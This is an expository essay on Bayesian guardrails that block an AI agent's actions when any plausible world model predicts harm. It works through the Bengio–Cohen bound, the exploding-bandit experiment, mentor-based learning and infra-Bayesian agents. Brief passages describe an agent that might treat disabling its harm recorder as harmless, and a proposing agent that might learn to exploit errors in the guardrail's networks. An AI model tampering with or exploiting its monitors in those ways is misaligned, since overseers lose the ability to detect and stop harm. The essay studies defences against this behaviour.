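### A list that keeps the true model

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) use a list of world models as a guardrail to check actions that another system proposes. The guardrail blocks an action if any model on the list gives it a probability of harm above a threshold C. They compare the models to a committee of wise people, one of whom has the correct theory, though nobody knows which. A majority vote could overrule that member, but the committee's highest estimate of the probability of harm can't be lower than the correct one.

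Their rule for membership ranks the models by posterior weight and keeps the model in position n if

weight(n) ≥ α × [ weight(1) + weight(2) + … + weight(n) ]

With weights of 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05, the shares to compare with α are 1, 0.375, 0.158 and 0.05. An α of 0.1 therefore keeps three models, and an α of 0.2 keeps two. Suppose the four models put the probability that an action causes harm at 0.01, 0.02, 0.2 and 0.9.

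| Rule | Estimated harm | Decision at C = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Average over the posterior | 0.086 | Allow |
| List with α = 0.2 | 0.02 | Allow |
| List with α = 0.1 | 0.2 | Block |
| List with α = 0.04 | 0.9 | Block |

A short list can be less cautious than the average, because it gives no weight at all to the models it leaves out.

The bound is safe whenever the true model is on the list, so we need to know how far unlucky data can lower that model's posterior weight. Suppose two models have equal prior weight, and the true one gives some outcome a probability of 0.5 while its rival gives it 0.8. If the outcome occurs, the true model's weight falls from 0.5 to 0.385; otherwise it rises to 0.714. The reciprocals of these weights are 2.6 and 1.4, which average 2, the reciprocal of the original weight. In general, the reciprocal of the true model's posterior weight never rises on average,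 whatever the models are and however the agent collects its data.

A gambler playing fair games has at most a 5% chance of ever multiplying a stake by 20. Ville's inequality extends this to any non-negative quantity that never rises on average. The reciprocal of the true model's posterior weight is such a quantity, so it has a probability of at most δ of ever reaching 1/δ times its starting value. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true model's posterior weight therefore never falls below δ times its prior weight. The weights on the right-hand side of the membership rule add up to at most 1, so if α is less than δ times the true model's prior weight, the true model stays on the list at all times with probability at least 1 − δ.

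Like a confidence sequence, this guarantee holds no matter how many times the data are checked. It also holds in the true environment, whereas a credible region's coverage is correct only on average over the prior. The guarantee still depends on the prior through the condition on α. With 1,024 equally likely models and δ = 5%, α must be below 0.00005, so a model stays on the list until its weight falls below about 1/20,000 of the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it.

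How quickly the list shrinks depends on whether the data can separate the models. In the running example, suppose the true probability of s3 is 0.5 and half the observed transitions lead there. Removing a rival that has the same prior weight but puts the probability at 0.3 takes about 114 transitions. If each model's prior weight were one in a million, it would take about 193. A rival that differs from the truth only about something that hasn't happened yet stays on the list however much other data arrives.

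Bengio and colleagues also show that no better proof could relax the limit in general. In their example, the true model and a rival differ only in their predictions for the first observation. The rival assigns probability 1 to a result that has probability only δ under the true model. If that result occurs, the true model's posterior weight falls to roughly δ times its prior and stays there, because the two models make the same predictions afterwards.

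Keeping models that the data can't separate can help prevent tampering. While a system for recording harm works, "harm occurred" and "harm was recorded" fit the data equally well. A learner that settled on the second interpretation could later treat disabling the recorder as harmless. With a small enough α, both interpretations probably stay on the list as long as the recorder works. If the true model counts tampering as harm, the guardrail can then block the first attempt to disable the recorder.

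For independent data, Bengio and colleagues prove a simpler result that needs no α. With enough data, the true model has a higher posterior weight than any other. The guardrail can then use the model with the highest product of posterior weight and harm probability. That model's product is at least as large as the true model's, and its weight is no larger, so its harm probability must be at least as high. The theorem doesn't specify how much data is enough. In the four-model example, this rule picks the last model, which gives a harm probability of 0.9.

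### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested these rules on a slot machine with ten arms. Each arm has ten known features, each 0 or 1, and a hidden vector of ten zeros and ones determines which features count toward the reward. An arm's mean reward is the number of its features that count, and individual rewards vary around that mean with a standard deviation of 1. There are 1,024 possible hidden vectors, all equally likely at the start. The agent updates their probabilities after every reward and tends to choose arms with high expected rewards.

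The harm in this test is an explosion, which happens when a reward exceeds a threshold and ends the episode. The threshold is the average, over episodes, of the best arm's mean reward. Pulling an arm whose mean reward equals the threshold causes an explosion half the time, and the mean has to be about 1.3 lower to bring the risk below 10%. An episode also ends after 25 steps or if the guardrail blocks every arm.

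The experiment compared four guardrails over 10,000 episodes at several values of C. One blocked arms according to the list, one used the product rule, one averaged the harm probability over the posterior, and one used the true model, which the others did not have.

With α close to 1, the list guardrail blocked few actions and the agent often died. Raising α increased the reward at first, but at C = 0.1 the highest values began to lower the reward because too many episodes ended early. With α close to 0, the guardrail blocked almost every action, so both deaths and rewards were low. Intermediate values gave results similar to averaging, sometimes better and sometimes worse. The product rule was about as cautious as a list with a low α, although its theorem requires independent data and these data were not independent.

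Even with the cheating guardrail, the agent died often at C = 0.1. A 10% risk at each of 25 steps compounds to a 93% risk over the episode, so a correct bound on each action's risk doesn't make a sequence of actions safe.

A separate test of the bound used an agent that chose arms at random, with no blocking and no deaths. The theorem guarantees that the list's estimate is at least the true harm probability in a fraction 1 − 1,024α of cases, so it guarantees nothing once α exceeds about 0.001. At larger values, the estimate was high enough far more often than the theorem requires. But for actions with a true harm probability of 0.5, a large α usually gave an estimate that was too low. The high overall success rate came from less dangerous actions, where an underestimate matters less. Tuning α by that overall rate could therefore produce a guardrail that fails on the actions it most needs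 to block.

### The cost of guarding against untested possibilities

A list long enough to be safe may also block harmless actions. Suppose nobody has ever opened a particular window. Some model on the list may match the true environment until someone opens the window and then predict disaster, and only opening the window could refute that model. Cohen and Hutter's theorem covers every unprecedented event in its class, including harmless ones.

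Their agent can escape because the mentor may open the window. If rewards then continue, the posterior weight of the twin that predicted zero reward immediately drops to zero. The guardrail of Bengio and colleagues has no such mechanism. Simple theories under which safe actions are harmful can remain plausible after any amount of data, so Bengio and colleagues list a limit on overcaution as an open problem and suggest adding a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour.

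Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, prove that, in general, any algorithm must either keep asking a mentor for help or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's policy belongs to a class that a learner could learn if catastrophes were impossible, both the regret and the rate of asking can approach zero. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extend this to MDPs with infinitely many states and mistakes that the learner can't undo. Their learner transfers knowledge between similar states, and its total regret and number of questions both grow more slowly than the number of time steps. The assumption about which states are similar partly replaces the prior over world models that Cohen and Hutter use.

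Another option is to be cautious about what the mentor would do. In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021), which Cohen and Hutter wrote with Neel Nanda, the learner deliberately underestimates the probability that the mentor would take each action. If its estimates for the available actions add up to 0.9, it asks for help the remaining 10% of the time. This bounds the probability that the learner causes an event that would have been unlikely under the mentor, and requests for help become rare. Bengio and colleagues adapted a theorem from that paper to prove that the true model stays on their list. But an imitator has no reason to outperform its mentor, as Cohen and Hutter's reward-seeking agent can.

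### Finding the dangerous models

The exploding bandit is small enough for a computer to check all 1,024 models. With 30 features instead of ten, there would be more than a billion models, and the 95% guarantee would require an α below 5 × 10⁻¹¹. Cohen and Hutter say their agent is tractable only for very simple collections of models.

Sampling from the posterior is a poor substitute for a full search because, like a small ensemble, it can miss improbable models. At α = 0.00005, a model with a posterior weight of 0.0001 belongs on the list, but 10,000 independent samples would miss it 37% of the time. Bengio and colleagues accept that approximating the list is much harder than approximating the posterior. They propose training neural networks to estimate the posterior and to search for plausible models that predict harm. The networks would still make errors, and they ask how to prevent the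 agent that proposes actions from learning to exploit those errors.

### When the true model has no prior weight

The guarantees for the pessimistic agent and the guardrail assume that the true model has positive prior weight. Bengio and colleagues show what can happen otherwise, using a fair coin and a learner that considers only two models, which put the probability of heads at 0.8 and 0.2. Each extra head multiplies the odds in favour of the first model by four, and each extra tail divides them by four. After 100 tosses, the numbers of heads and tails typically differ by about ten, which favours one model by about a million to one. Chance determines which model is favoured, and the posterior keeps swinging between near-certainty in each model forever.

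The list doesn't prevent the guardrail from underestimating harm. If heads is harmful, the true probability of harm is 0.5. With α = 0.02, the list after 100 tosses contains only the 0.2 model in 38% of datasets. The guardrail then estimates the probability of harm as 0.2, less than half the true value, while a list of both models would have given a safe bound of 0.8.

The assumption that the collection contains the true model is easier to believe if the collection is very large. Cohen and Hutter suggest including every world model that a computer can approximate in a certain sense, which they argue makes the assumption innocuous. But the prior weight is then spread over far more models. If a model's weight halves with every extra bit in its description, a true model that takes 1,000 bits to describe has a weight of about 10⁻³⁰¹. A 95% guarantee would need an even smaller α, which would make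 the list impossible to compute.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) take a similar view of the assumption in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. They propose a "Scientist AI", a predictor that approximates a Bayesian posterior over statements about the world. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), an earlier account of the proposal, argues for keeping several competing theories because failing to represent the uncertainty among them can produce confident errors. The 2026 paper still requires the class to contain a correct model, and defends this on the grounds that natural language, mathematics and code of unlimited length can express every known scientific model.

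Its guardrail, however, now uses an average over models instead of the worst model on a list. It withholds an answer if the predictor estimates that releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm by more than a set amount. The paper's safety claims are therefore relative to the posterior, and it leaves open whether the posterior captures the relevant hazards. In the four-model example, such an average gave a probability of harm of 0.086, although one model gave 0.9.

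The 2026 paper also has to assume that many individually acceptable releases don't add up to an unacceptable risk. If 500 answers each raised the log-odds of harm by 0.01 and the effects accumulated, a risk of one in 10,000 would grow to about 1.5%. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues respond to objections about finite data and imperfect computation by arguing that such errors may call for wider safety margins and more abstention, but don't by themselves give the predictor an incentive to steer events. That reply addresses hidden goals, but not the case where a posterior undistorted by such goals still misses a danger, which they place outside the scope of their argument.

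The other reply is to use partial theories, as Bengio, Cohen and colleagues had suggested, so that no single model has to be right about everything. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) studies hypotheses of this kind. Each one specifies only a set of possible outcome distributions for each action, and an adversary may choose any of them at every step. For example, a hypothesis that puts the probability of success between 0.3 and 0.7 remains correct even if the probability changes constantly within that range. The learner still needs one correct hypothesis, but that hypothesis can leave most of the world unexplained.

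In return, the learner's regret is measured only against the best guarantee that the correct hypothesis allows. Kosoy and Pathak give a polynomial-time algorithm for a linear version of the problem, with regret of order √T up to logarithmic factors. Several small generalisations are NP-hard, so partial hypotheses let the learner assume less, but learning with them can still be computationally hard.

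Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, tested a related agent on a two-armed slot machine whose arms pay 1 with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. In risky worlds, the better-paying arm occasionally costs 1,000. The agent assigns no probabilities to the world being safe or risky and plans for the worse of the two, but it uses an ordinary prior over which arm pays more.

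When 99% of worlds were risky, a Bayesian agent that put this share at 1% suffered a catastrophe in 65% of runs, compared with 4% for both the worst-case agent and a Bayesian agent with the correct prior. The misinformed agent's prior still gave the true world positive weight, so a list like that of Bengio, Cohen and colleagues could have protected it. The arms had two equally likely arrangements, so each risky world had a prior weight of 0.005, and a 95% guarantee would have needed an α below 0.00025.

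When only 1% of worlds were risky, the worst-case agent had no catastrophes, while a Bayesian agent with the correct prior had one in 1.5% of runs. But the worst-case agent's median regret was 39.6, compared with 0.4 for the Bayesian agent. In a safe world, a regret of 39.6 means choosing the worse arm 99 times, and a regret of 0.4 means choosing it once.
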